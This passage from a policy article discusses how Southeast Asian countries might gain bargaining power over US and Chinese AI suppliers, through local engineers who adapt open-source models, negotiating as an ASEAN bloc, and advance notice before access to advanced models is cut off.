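Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, focuses on bargaining power. "We should be able to say no, even at the community data level," she told a forum in Jakarta, according to The Jakarta Post. She fears that countries that can't refuse will keep supplying labour, resources and data for systems that mainly benefit others. Her argument applies to both Chinese and American suppliers, and to a village in Tarlac as well as a ministry.

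A country can credibly refuse a supplier's bad terms if it has engineers who can adapt and run a downloaded model. Foong Chee Mun, who heads the Malaysian company YTL AI Labs, told The Wire China that open-source AI "is something that you can control". Training such engineers costs far less than designing chips, and their skills stay useful whichever model comes next.

The capacity would still depend on foreign technology, since the engineers would mostly be adapting American and Chinese models on foreign chips. Chan thinks full autonomy is unrealistic for most of the region. But a government that turns down both offers may leave people who didn't make that choice with worse tools in their hospitals and schools for years.

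The ASEAN states would have more leverage to refuse the US offer if they negotiated together. Simanjuntak suggests that they could use their new digital economy agreement as a basis for negotiating with Washington as a bloc, but she thinks this is unlikely. The region's critical minerals are concentrated in Indonesia and the Philippines, so the countries that could add most to the bloc's leverage also have the strongest incentive to make separate deals. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia have already signed separate trade agreements with the United States.

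She also proposes a guarantee of advance notice before Washington restricts access to an advanced model. This would be easier to agree on than minerals, since all 11 states would benefit, whichever group they belong to. Thirty days' notice would not prevent a cut-off, but it would give a ministry time to switch to a fallback it had already tested.
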